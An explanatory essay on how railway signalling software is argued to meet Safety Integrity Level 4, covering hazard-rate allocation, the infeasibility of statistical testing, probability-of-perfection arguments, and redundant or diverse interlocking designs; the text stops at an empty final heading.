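# How SIL 4 railway signalling software is justified without statistical testing

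## What a SIL 4 claim says about signalling software

Railway signalling keeps trains apart and stops them from running over points that are set the wrong way. Mechanical levers and later electrical relays did this work for more than a century, but computers have taken over a growing part of it since the 1980s. A programming mistake can send two trains onto the same piece of track, so suppliers develop the software to Safety Integrity Level 4 (SIL 4), the highest of four grades of required confidence in a safety function. European standards associate SIL 4 with a dangerous failure rate of between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years of running. Nobody ran the software for anywhere near that long before it carried passengers, so railways accepted other kinds of evidence. Judging that evidence requires knowing what a SIL 4 claim means.

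### One junction

For example, a branch line may join a main line at a single set of points, the movable rails that guide wheels from one track to another. Signal M controls trains arriving on the main line, and signal B controls trains arriving on the branch. When a signaller requests a route past M, the request goes to the interlocking, the system that lets a signal clear only when the route is set, locked and free of conflicting movements. The interlocking checks that no train stands on the track ahead and that no branch train already has the junction. It moves the points to the main-line position, waits for a trackside detector to confirm that they are in position, and locks them. It also holds B at red. M clears only after all of this is done, and the points stay locked until the train has passed over them.

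A wrong-side failure is a signalling failure that leaves the railway less safe. Here that could mean M and B showing proceed at the same time, or the points moving under a train. If M sticks at red although the route is ready, the equipment has also failed, but the train waits and nobody gets hurt. Signalling engineers design for that outcome wherever they can. But *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), Abbott Risk Consulting's guidance note for railway projects, points out that when signals have failed to red, staff move trains by operating rules, which protect less well.

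Train protection guards against a driver overlooking a red signal. It supervises the train's speed and limit of movement, and brakes the train if it exceeds either. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), whose functions the European Commission laid down in a 2023 regulation, the on-board computer measures how far the train has travelled and fixes its position using transponders in the track. It calculates a speed limit for each point ahead from the train's braking performance and data received from the trackside, and intervenes when the train exceeds that limit. If the computer places the train 300 metres short of its true position, it will brake too late for signal B. This is also a wrong-side failure, and it can happen even when the interlocking is working correctly.

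### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Three standards from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, govern the SIL 4 claim. Each has a counterpart from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Railway applications* (2025), the current edition of IEC 62425, describes the set as the railway version of IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety electronics.

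| European standard | IEC counterpart | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 | IEC 62278 | The whole system: risk assessment, safety requirements, choice of SIL |
| EN 50129 | IEC 62425 | Electronic signalling systems: their hardware and the safety case |
| EN 50128, replaced in 2023 by EN 50716 | IEC 62279 (based on EN 50128) | Software development |

EN 50126 divides the work between the railway and its supplier. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2015), a draft of the standard's second part, shows this division as an hourglass. In the upper half, the railway assesses risk. It treats the future system as a black box, identifies what could go wrong at its boundary and how severe the consequences could be, and decides how much risk to accept. In the lower half, the supplier looks for causes inside the system. A list of hazards and safety requirements connects the two halves. The draft's example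 of a hazard is unintended train motion, which may lead to a collision on the line or a passenger's fall in a station, depending on where the train is.

For each hazard, the railway can set a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest acceptable number of occurrences per hour. Analysts derive it from the limit that law or policy sets on accidents and an estimate of how often the hazard would lead to one. At the junction, for example, two conflicting proceed signals cause harm only if two trains arrive close together and neither driver stops in time.

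Several functions may be able to cause the same hazard, and then they have to share its rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the railway tolerates conflicting permissions at the junction at 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and that a dangerous failure of train detection, of point locking or of signal control would each be enough to produce them. The rates of separate causes add up, so the supplier might allot 3 × 10⁻⁹ to each function. That allotment is the tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR). The supplier then looks it up:

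| TFFR per hour | SIL | The same rate as one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 4 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 to 114 years |

All three functions come out at SIL 4. The right-hand column is plain arithmetic and does not appear in the standards.

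Abbott Risk Consulting insist that engineers use the table only to derive a SIL from a rate, and not to work out how often a SIL 4 function fails. The guidance makes an exception for a SIL assigned by judgement, without a rate. Any calculation must then aim at the strictest end of the band, which for SIL 4 would be 10⁻⁹. A SIL also belongs to a function in a particular application, never to a product, so "a SIL 4 interlocking" is shorthand, which the guidance calls bad practice. According to the summary by EVS (2017), the Estonian standards body, EN 50126 does not allow SILs for non-electronic functions, such as that of the steel bar that locks the points.

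### Random and systematic failures

How the supplier uses the rate depends on the kind of failure. Random failures are hardware failures with physical causes, such as a relay contact welding shut or a capacitor drying out. No one can predict when a particular capacitor will fail, but engineers can use manufacturers' records of very many capacitors to estimate a failure rate for the part and then for the circuit.

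A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. For example, the programmer of the junction's interlocking might overlook one sequence, in which the signaller cancels the route from M and requests the route from B within the same half second. The program then clears B before M has gone back to red. No component has broken, and the same sequence will cause the same failure at every junction that runs this program. Hardware can also fail systematically, for instance when a designer picks a component that cannot withstand a train's vibration.

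All software failures are systematic. A program has no parts that age, and it does the same thing every time it is given the same inputs and stored data. If it does something dangerous, the fault lies in its specification, design or code. A faulty memory chip can make a sound program misbehave, but that is a hardware failure and is already included in the hardware calculation.

The distinction between random and systematic failures is less deep than it looks. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, a 2019 conference paper, the retired signalling engineer Roger Short argues that a capacitor also fails by strict physical law and seems random only because nobody knows its exact condition. To an operator who does not know about the half-second mistake, the resulting signal failure seems random too. On Short's account, all failures are systematic from one point of view and random from another,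 and the practical difference is how well anyone can predict their probability. This seems right, and it helps avoid the common mistake of thinking that systematic software failures have no rate. Engineers can count the failures after the fact and divide by the hours of service. They cannot yet work out the rate beforehand, as they do for capacitors, because they have no method for it.

### The rule on quantified targets

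When a supplier shows that a function meets its numerical target, EN 50126 specifies that "only random failures are considered in the evaluation of the TFFR" (quoted in Short). The supplier controls systematic failures through the qualitative measures set for the SIL: prescribed techniques for specifying, coding, checking and testing, and a degree of independence between the people who do these things.

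Abbott Risk Consulting apply the rule to a train door controller, which must not release the doors or allow traction at the wrong moment. Its functions must reach SIL 4. A fault tree, which traces a hazard down to the component failures that could combine to cause it, shows that random hardware failures occur at no more than 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For the embedded software, the supplier picks techniques for SIL 4 from EN 50128 and gives evidence that competent people applied them, without giving a failure rate.

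Analysts can set the probability of software failure to zero in the fault tree. The guidance describes this as a way to exclude software from the calculation, "not an assumption that software does not fail". However, it can also hide a real hazard. Suppose a memory fault arises at 10⁻⁵ per hour and endangers trains only if a self-checking program misses it. Multiplying 10⁻⁵ by a software failure probability of zero gives a hazard rate of zero. In such cases analysts have to give the program a nonzero probability of failure, and the guidance describes an equal split between hardware and software as arbitrary.

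The European Commission's 2023 regulation also sets its THR "for random failures". The THR is 10⁻⁹ per hour for the hazard that a train exceeds the speed or distance limits given to ETCS, and it applies separately to the on-board equipment and the trackside. The *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (2022), from the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), likewise describes the agency's harmonised design targets as requirements for random hardware failures. According to the guide, meeting them makes the risk acceptable only if the supplier has also controlled systematic failures through recognised standards and has safely integrated the system into the railway.

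### Who accepts the safety case

Both halves of the demonstration go into the safety case, which is the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The CENELEC draft calls for evidence of quality management, safety management, and functional and technical safety. Before the system is accepted, an independent safety assessor should examine it and its safety case and report whether the design meets the requirements. The party responsible for building the system into a larger one, or for its final use, then decides whether to accept it, and the law may add conditions.

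The junction would normally have more than one safety case. The interlocking computer can have its own as a generic product, and the computer programmed with one country's signalling principles can have another as a generic application. A second railway may reuse the assessment of either, but not the assessment of the specific application, which is the system as installed at this junction with its points and two signals.

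European Union law requires the independent check. Under the Commission's 2023 regulation, an accredited or recognised assessment body must examine how the supplier or railway managed the risks of an ETCS change. Where the project follows the CENELEC standards, the same body takes the place of the assessor those standards require. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026), which replaced the annexes of the 2023 text, puts all signalling subsystems under the EU's common regulation on risk assessment, including those for which it gives no technical specification. The assessment bodies examine what the supplier did and whether it meets the requirements, but they do not measure a failure rate for the software.

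### The rate that users expect

The calculation of the failure rate for a SIL 4 function therefore leaves out the function's software. But the table lists that rate in the same row as SIL 4, so a railway that buys the function will naturally suppose that its software fails dangerously no more than once in 10⁸ hours. Short calls the relationship between SIL and failure rate "somewhat equivocal" and thinks the buyer's expectation is reasonable. If systematic failures turn out to be much more frequent than the TFFR, the function has not achieved the integrity that the railway asked for, whatever rate the fault tree gives.

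The arithmetic supports his argument. One dangerous software failure among a hundred interlockings in twenty years is a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and excluding software failures from the calculation does not lower it. That rate would put the function in the SIL 3 band even if its hardware met 10⁻⁹ per hour exactly, and the hardware would contribute less than a fiftieth of the total.

Still, there are good reasons not to read the row as a guarantee about software. Short reports that EN 50128 prescribed the same qualitative measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4. If the measures produced the rate, the same measures would have to produce two rates a factor of ten apart. Short also writes that the pairing of measures with rates was an expert opinion, held by the groups who wrote the standards and endorsed by the industry when the drafts went out for public enquiry. There was far too little experience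 to establish it as a fact, and no accepted method of analysis could replace that experience.

Professional guidance also leaves unclear whether a SIL implies a failure rate. Abbott Risk Consulting state that a SIL relates to engineering effort, not to the safety performance achieved, and that a system developed to SIL 4 may perform like one of SIL 2. Later in the same document, they say that once a supplier has followed the processes for a SIL, the rate of hazards from systematic causes "should lie within the stated range". They also report that some railway projects have used the highest failure rate in the SIL's band for the software in their fault trees. EN 50128 does not support this practice, but Abbott Risk Consulting consider it not unreasonable, because the standard would be open to challenge if software developed under it routinely failed more often than that.

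For the claim itself, the guidance recommends more cautious wording that gives no failure rate. The supplier should write that the requirement was for a function of the given SIL, that the supplier followed the standard's processes for that SIL, and that an independent assessment confirmed this.

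## Failure rates and freedom from faults as two different claims

Describing the processes a supplier followed does not establish how the software will behave in service. The supplier can go further by claiming a failure rate, for instance that the interlocking program fails dangerously less than once in 10⁹ hours. Or it can claim that the program is fault-free, meaning that it contains no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure in its intended use. The second claim seems bolder because it implies a dangerous failure rate of zero, but Littlewood (1996) writes in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* that he might accept it while rejecting a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The case for zero faults is a logical argument that the program is simple enough to be completely right. A supplier that claims 10⁻⁹ instead accepts that there may be faults and has to show that they almost never cause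 a dangerous failure, which takes far more evidence than anyone can collect before the software enters service.

### How long a failure-free test must last

The half-second mistake at the junction causes failures at a rate that depends on how often signallers and trains produce the fatal sequence. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, models this. The program receives K inputs per hour, and each has the same small probability p of triggering a failure. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is (1 − p)^(Kt). This is very nearly e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

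Suppose a supplier tests the program for t hours, sees no dangerous failure, and wants to claim a rate below λ. The claim could be wrong, because a program with a rate of exactly λ would still pass the test with probability e^(−λt). To hold that risk at 5%, the supplier has to test until e^(−λt) has fallen to 0.05. For any confidence level C, the time needed is:

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The number of failure-free operating hours needed to demonstrate a given failure rate is about 3.0 divided by that rate for 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by it for 99%. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, 95% confidence requires about 3 × 10⁹ hours, which is about 342,000 years for one interlocking or 342 years for a thousand running in parallel.

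| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One unit | A thousand units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁸ (upper edge of SIL 4) | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (lower edge of SIL 4) | 3 × 10⁹ | 342,000 years | 342 years |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10¹² | 342 million years | 342,000 years |

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions a real counterpart to the last row, a safety-critical processor for urban trains whose probability of failure had to stay below 10⁻¹² per hour.

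### What the formula assumes

In the Gresham College lecture *Safety-Critical Systems*, Thomas (2017) says this arithmetic holds only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the test inputs, no dangerous failure went undetected, and the software has not changed. He thinks most arguments for reusing software in safety-critical applications fail all three conditions.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of inputs in future use be identical to that in the operating history, since a single difference can invalidate the prediction. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating history contains no such combination and no failures. At a new site the combination occurs occasionally, and each time the software stops performing its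 safety function. They also describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Missed failures would be just as much of a problem at the junction. Signals M and B could both show proceed for a few seconds in the middle of the night, with no train near, and no one would record it. A supplier that finds a fault during the test will want to repair it, but then it is testing a new program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without failure.

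The formula also requires the chance of failure to be independent of what the program did before, a condition that may be difficult for interlockings to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood allow for programs with some memory, provided that they return to a known state between tasks, as many reactor protection systems do. An interlocking carries its locked routes over from one request to the next, and an assessor would have to show that this does not invalidate the calculation.

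### Attempts to shorten the test

Since suppliers repair the faults they find, they could plot how reliability improves with each repair and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of debugging. Assuming that the trend would continue, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

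Testing tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Nobody can test long enough to find each of these faults, but together they may cause more failures than a SIL 4 target allows.

Running the tests faster than real time is a more promising idea. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving ten inputs per second would need over a million years of testing for their target, but a system receiving one input per hour would need only 32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A hundred computers could finish this in four months. They set the result aside because such slow systems are not usually real-time systems. But a quiet junction may well get only a few route requests per hour, so that reason is not enough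 to dismiss the idea for interlockings.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing possible. The claim such testing can support then depends on whether the simulation and the program that judges the outputs are trustworthy. At a junction, a test input would have to be a whole history of requests, train movements and detector signals, with the right timing. If the engineers who wrote the simulator never imagined a cancellation and a new request within the same half second, a billion simulated hours will not reveal a mistake in how the software handles them.

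### What the tester believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to treat the matter with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a probability distribution over the possible failure rates (the prior) and revises it in the light of the test. An observer with no idea of the rate might treat all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the revised distribution for λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over this distribution gives the chance of surviving a further t hours:

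t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀, this probability is 50%. So an interlocking that has run for ten years without a dangerous failure has, on this evidence alone, a 50% chance of running for another ten without one. For a 50% chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, it must already have run for 10⁹ hours without a dangerous failure. Thomas also uses 50%, the probability of surviving the next t₀ hours, as the confidence that the failure rate is below 1/t₀, but the formula for confidence gives 63%.

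Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, since engineers usually know something about the supplier and its methods. But they show how much such knowledge would have to contribute. In one of their examples, the requirement is a 50% chance of surviving 10⁶ hours, and the test lasts 10³ hours. To reach 50% after the test, the observer must already have put the chance at 46% before it. The test adds only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence has to come from whatever convinced the observer beforehand.

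The choice of prior is open to dispute, as the 1993 paper acknowledges, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. The paper is often credited with setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10⁴ or 10⁵ demands, but its authors deny having set one. What a supplier can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence it can practically collect.

### What the standards ask for

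The general standard, IEC 61508, does include this kind of calculation. In the 2010 edition, Annex D of Part 7 gives "initial guidelines" for assessing existing software from its operating experience. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, it relies on the same theory as the formula above. They calculate how many failure-free hours each SIL requires, and their figure for a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour is 3 × 10⁸ hours at 95% confidence or 4.6 × 10⁸ at 99%.

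Ladkin and Littlewood find the annex sparse and in places misleading. Assessors have told Ladkin of many developers who just want to enter their operating hours and get a SIL, as happens with proven-in-use claims. The standard does not require anyone to do the calculation properly, or at all. It sets a target failure rate for the safety function, but it recommends development methods for the software instead of requiring a demonstration that the software meets its part of that target. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an "apparent oddity". They argue that if the function has to meet a rate, its software must too, and they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated this to an assessor.

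The 2001 edition of the railway standard, EN 50128, took a similar approach. It had chapters on software verification, testing and validation, and an annex with criteria for selecting techniques. A supplier that selected probabilistic testing would still need at least the 3 × 10⁸ hours to demonstrate a SIL 4 failure rate.

### What good practice is evidence for

A SIL 4 development process may show that software is free of certain faults even if it does not show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. A reviewer who works through every order in which requests can reach the junction's interlocking may find the half-second mistake, and the supplier will then remove it. If the reviewer misses it, the failure rate depends on how often signallers cancel and request routes that quickly, which the review does not measure. Similarly, a proof can exclude a class of faults, but if it has a gap, an engineer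 cannot use the proof to work out how often trains will encounter the cases it missed.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that recommended practice, which aims to avoid faults, remove them and prove their absence, supports a claim about the "probability of perfection", meaning the probability that the software has no faults. It does not show that a program with faults fails less often than a stated rate. In their view, standards that pair practices with rates confuse how low a rate the supplier claims with how much confidence the claim deserves. More rigorous work should raise the probability of perfection, but there is no reason why it should move the failure rate from one SIL band to the next.

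No one can be certain that a program of realistic size is fault-free, so the claim is expressed as a probability, which Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) call Pp in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. If Pp is 0.9, the software has at least a 0.9 chance of running without failure for any period, however long. The claim is also easier to transfer than a failure rate. If two junctions present the same range of situations, software that is fault-free at one is fault-free at the other, even if a situation that is rare at the first occurs daily at the second. The claim is also useful for two-channel systems in which one channel is possibly fault-free.

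A 90% chance that a program is fault-free can be a stronger or weaker claim than a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, depending on the total operating time. At that rate, a single interlocking has a 0.03% chance of failing dangerously in thirty years, so the failure rate is the far stronger claim. But if a thousand interlockings run the same program for thirty years, the chance of at least one dangerous failure is 23% at that rate, and at most 10% if the program has a 90% chance of being fault-free.

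A 90% chance that the software is fault-free leaves a 10% chance that it has a fault, and passengers would want to know how often it would then fail. Strigini and Povyakalo raise the same worry about aircraft. A 90% chance might satisfy the wording of the rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, but faulty software might fail on one flight in a hundred, which nobody would accept. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore want some evidence about how the software would behave if it were faulty, and failure-free operation can provide it.

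### Combining the two kinds of evidence

The usual obstacle to applying Bayesian statistics is choosing the prior, because an expert would have to state not only Pp but also how likely each possible failure rate is if the software is faulty. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can do this. People learn to judge probabilities by making many predictions and quickly finding out whether they were right, and experts in safety-critical software, unlike weather forecasters, don't get that experience. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore ask experts only for Pp and assume the worst about everything else.

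For a future period as long as the past one, a short argument gives the result. Let x be the chance that a faulty program survives one period. Its chance of surviving two is x². If faulty programs differ in their failure rates, the average of x² is at least the square of the average of x, so differences between them can only improve the prediction. The worst case is therefore a single failure rate shared by all faulty programs. After one failure-free period, the chance of surviving another is then:

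(Pp + (1 − Pp)x²) / (Pp + (1 − Pp)x)

This expression is smallest when x = √Pp / (1 + √Pp), where its value is 2√Pp / (1 + √Pp). With Pp = 0.9, the bound is 0.974.

If 900 of a thousand programs are fault-free, then in the worst case each of the other 100 has a 49% chance of surviving the first period. About 49 of them do, which leaves 949 programs. About half of those 49 fail in the second period, so 924 of the 949, or 97.4%, survive it. This is the worst case because more frequent faults would have appeared in the first period, and rarer ones would cause fewer failures in the second.

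Strigini and Povyakalo themselves say "more than 95%" for this case. They work with separate demands on a protection system and note that the method extends to continuous operation. The same expression, with the exponent adjusted, covers other lengths of time:

| Pp before any operation | Next period a tenth as long | Equally long | Ten times as long | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.828 | 0.596 | 0.5 |
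| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.99 |

A probability of 0.974 is much better than the even odds from operating experience alone, but it falls short of a SIL 4 failure rate. An interlocking that has run for ten years would still have up to a 2.6% chance of a dangerous failure in the next ten. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that chance would be 0.009%, about 300 times smaller. To reach 0.009% by this method, the railway would have to start with a Pp of about 0.99965.

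The bound uses operating experience, so it also depends on the earlier conditions about inputs, detection and changes. It is conservative only for the question it answers. The 0.949 chance of the software now being fault-free, which the thousand programs might suggest, is not a worst case. If the faulty programs had failure rates so low that nearly all of them survived, the chance would still be close to 0.9. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using the calculation to derive any second figure of this kind.

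### Where a probability of 0.9 could come from

Everything so far depends on Pp, so the value of 0.9 needs evidence behind it. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support it. One is the supplier's track record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula that can be applied here. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If success means a fault-free product, a supplier would need eight successes in a row for 0.9 and 98 for 0.99.

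The other way is to estimate how many faults there were before verification and what share of them verification catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that programs of this kind have two dangerous faults on average and that verification catches 95% of them. On average 0.1 faults remain, and if faults occur independently, the chance that none remains is e^(−0.1), or about 0.9. If the programs had twenty faults on average at the start, verification would have to catch 99.5% of them to give the same chance.

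Both arguments depend on facts that no one can know for certain. The eight earlier products passed close scrutiny and ran for a long time without trouble, but this doesn't prove they were fault-free. Nor can anyone be sure how many faults a program had in the first place. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore settle for "quasi-fault-freeness", which means that a product's probability of failure is either zero or very close to it. A long, clean history makes this likely, and they show that a prediction can stay conservative if it uses a small value in place of zero.

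This argument still needs data to support it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Rushby's *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposed experiments to test the theory that derives a conservative prediction of failure-free operation from confidence in fault-freeness. Without such results, the 0.9 confidence in fault-freeness is an expert's judgement. The expert can base it on an examination of whether the reviews, tests and proofs left anything out, but has no comparable basis for judging that the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ rather than 10⁻⁷.

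### Engineers who reject probabilities for design faults

Some engineers hold that a software failure is not the kind of thing that can have a probability. Short answers most of this objection in an account of random and systematic failures, and Thomas gives much the same reply. The objection has little force once it is clear that the probability applies to a program in use at a particular junction.

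Other engineers have a more practical complaint. Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners they respect who think it infeasible to put figures on design faults. These practitioners believe that demanding such figures from suppliers wastes resources and invites self-deception. They would rather improve assurance practices and leave the results unquantified.

These engineers have a point about self-deception, as the developers who want to "put in the numbers" show. But they also believe that some practices are better than others, and Littlewood and Strigini ask what "better" means. It must mean that systems which pass the better scrutiny have fewer accidents, or are more likely to have acceptably few, which is a claim about probability. An engineer who refuses to put 10⁻⁹ in a safety case may still need to say whether a proof makes a dangerous fault less likely than a code review does.

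### Compliance as a fallback

Littlewood and Strigini report that people also cite the infeasibility argument to defend existing certification rules, a use its proponents did not want. The defenders reason that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, it is right to accept software because the supplier complied with the standard. Littlewood and Strigini's example is DO-178B, the guidance for aircraft software, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods did not produce figures that could be trusted enough. The railway rule that excludes systematic failures from the TFFR calculation likewise leaves software errors without a numerical requirement.

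Statistical evidence of a SIL 4 failure rate is indeed unobtainable, but that does not make another sort of evidence sufficient. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that regulators require a very low failure probability and, since no one can prove it, adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later recalled that some people called this a caricature. It is a little unfair to the standards, since compliance may well be good evidence that software is fault-free. However, anyone who defends compliance on this ground has to state the probability that the software is fault-free, and must again justify a figure like 0.9.

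Littlewood and Strigini see other honest options. A regulator can refuse the system, accept it while admitting to limited confidence, or set a less stringent requirement, at least for its early years. The last two are political decisions about acceptable risk, and Littlewood and Strigini want them treated as such. Sometimes the requirement also turns out to be stricter than necessary. Littlewood gives the example of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, whose software-based protection system was originally required to fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. When it became clear that this would be very hard to justify, analysts reworked the safety case for the whole reactor and found that one in 1,000 would be enough. The reactor also had a much simpler hard-wired system, which could handle most of the demands if the software failed.

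## Redundancy and diversity

If the protection software at Sizewell B failed, the reactor still had its hard-wired system. Signalling suppliers build a comparable second line of defence into the interlocking itself. Some run the same program on several computers, some have a single processor check its own calculations, and some run two programs written by different people. All of these arrangements detect errors by comparing results, but only separately written programs can expose a mistake in the software, and only if the programmers have not made the same mistake.

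### Three computers with one program

British Rail developed the Solid State Interlocking (SSI) with two signalling companies and brought the first one into service at Leamington Spa in 1985. It has three central computers with identical hardware, software and track layout data. Each works out the commands for the points and signals and compares its results with those of the other two. If one computer disagrees, the others outvote it and shut it down, and trains keep running. If the remaining two then disagree, the interlocking stops and the signals go to red. Two computers would have been enough for safety, since any disagreement could stop the trains, but the third keeps the railway open when one component fails. Siemens uses the same two-out-of-three arrangement in its Trackguard Simis W interlocking.

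Voting works very well against random failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that each computer produces a dangerous hardware error once in 10⁵ hours, and that the others shut it down within a second. A wrong command gets through only if another computer makes the same error within that second. For any two computers, this happens at a rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ / 3,600, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour. The rates can be multiplied because a capacitor drying out in one computer does not make a capacitor in another dry out sooner. Engineers still have to rule out common causes, such as a power surge that damages all three computers.

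Voting does not catch the half-second mistake. All three computers receive the cancellation and the new request, carry out the same instructions and clear signal B too early, so the vote is unanimous. Moving the computers further apart does not help either. *The development of the new DS3 safety platform* (Steffens and Valvoda) describes interlockings that run on commercial computers in geographically separate data centres. If one data centre burns down, another can take over, but a mistake in a shared program is present in all of them.

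### One processor with coded data

French engineers developed the vital coded processor in the 1980s for train protection, and Line 14 of the Paris Métro later used it. The technique needs only one processor because every value carries an arithmetic check code. The processor stores each value multiplied by a very large fixed key, plus a signature specific to that variable.

Suppose a train may run as far as the 500-metre mark and has reached the 380-metre mark. The limit has the signature 11 and the position has the signature 4. To find the remaining distance, the processor subtracts one coded value from the other:

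- Limit: 97 × 500 + 11 = 48,511
- Position: 97 × 380 + 4 = 36,864
- Difference: 48,511 − 36,864 = 11,647 = 97 × 120 + 7

Suppose a processor has to subtract 380 metres from 500 metres. It stores each distance multiplied by a key, 97, plus a signature, which is 11 for the first distance and 4 for the second. The correct result is 11,647, and dividing it by 97 gives 120 metres with a remainder of 7. A software tool works out this remainder in advance from the program and the signatures (11 − 4 = 7), and a separate device withholds permission to proceed unless the remainder matches. If the processor adds instead of subtracting, it gets 85,375, which leaves a remainder of 15. If a memory fault raises the correct result by 1,024, the remainder is 61. If the processor picks up the wrong variable, it also picks up the wrong signature, which changes the remainder. Real systems also add a number that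 changes every cycle, so that a result left over from an earlier cycle fails the check too. A random error has about a one in 97 chance of producing the right remainder, and with a twelve-digit key that chance falls below one in a hundred billion.

Now suppose the program should also have subtracted a 50-metre safety margin, but the programmer forgot it. The train has only 70 metres left, but the processor calculates 120 metres with a remainder of 7. The check still passes because the tool derived the expected remainder from the same faulty program. The check can confirm that the processor carried out the program correctly, but it cannot detect a mistake in the program itself.

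Channels described as "diverse" may differ only in how they encode data. *Fail Safe Microprocessor Interlocking* describes the VPI interlocking, in which one processor handles safety data in "two diverse, independent channels". Each channel encodes the data differently, and permissive outputs require the two forms to correspond exactly. If a rule is wrong, its two encodings would still correspond, so this check would not detect the error.

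### Ericsson's two programs

Ericsson used two differently written programs in the interlocking at Gothenburg, Sweden. *Computerised Interlockings* (Steele, 1989) identifies this as the first computerised interlocking in service, in 1978. According to *Computer Controlled Interlocking System* (Andersson and Hagelin, 1981), two separate teams each wrote a program sequence, and both sequences ran in the same computer about once a second. Each sequence calculated a command for every signal and set of points and added check bits to it. The computer then sent out the command from one sequence with the check bits from the other, so the two results were compared outside the computer. The two sequences and their data occupied different parts of the memory, which helped to expose hardware faults.

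Both teams worked from the same safety conditions, which Ericsson had written as equations, with a set for each type of trackside device. Signalling and traffic experts examined the equations in detail, and Ericsson tested them in a simulator. Each program sequence had its own copy of the same equations, and the data describing each site's layout was also a single version stored twice. If one team had programmed the half-second mistake, the other team's sequence might well have disagreed and kept B at red, but both sequences would have cleared B if an equation had left out the condition that M must first return to red.

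In the successor system, ERILOCK 850, the two programs also encoded their data differently and compared intermediate results as well as final ones. Nordenfors and Sjoberg (1986), in *Computer-Controlled Electronic Interlocking System, ERILOCK 850*, explain that Ericsson used two programs because it had found no way to remove every software error and wanted to make the remaining ones harmless. But one of their design rules requires each program to be so free from errors that the chance of identical errors in both is negligible, which is sensible but assumes much of what the second program was supposed to provide.

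Suppliers can combine diversity with majority voting. *Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, describes the interlocking at Rome's Termini station, where three computers vote and each runs a different program. Separate teams wrote the programs in different languages and encoded the data differently.

Interlockings suit this kind of comparison better than many other systems. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that they work with binary values, such as a signal being on or off, so the programs do not disagree over rounding. However, two correct programs can still make different choices. When two trains approach a junction, holding either one is equally safe, but both programs have to hold the same one. The designers therefore have to prescribe common decision points, and each one leaves the programmers less freedom to write different programs.

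### Elektra's safety bag

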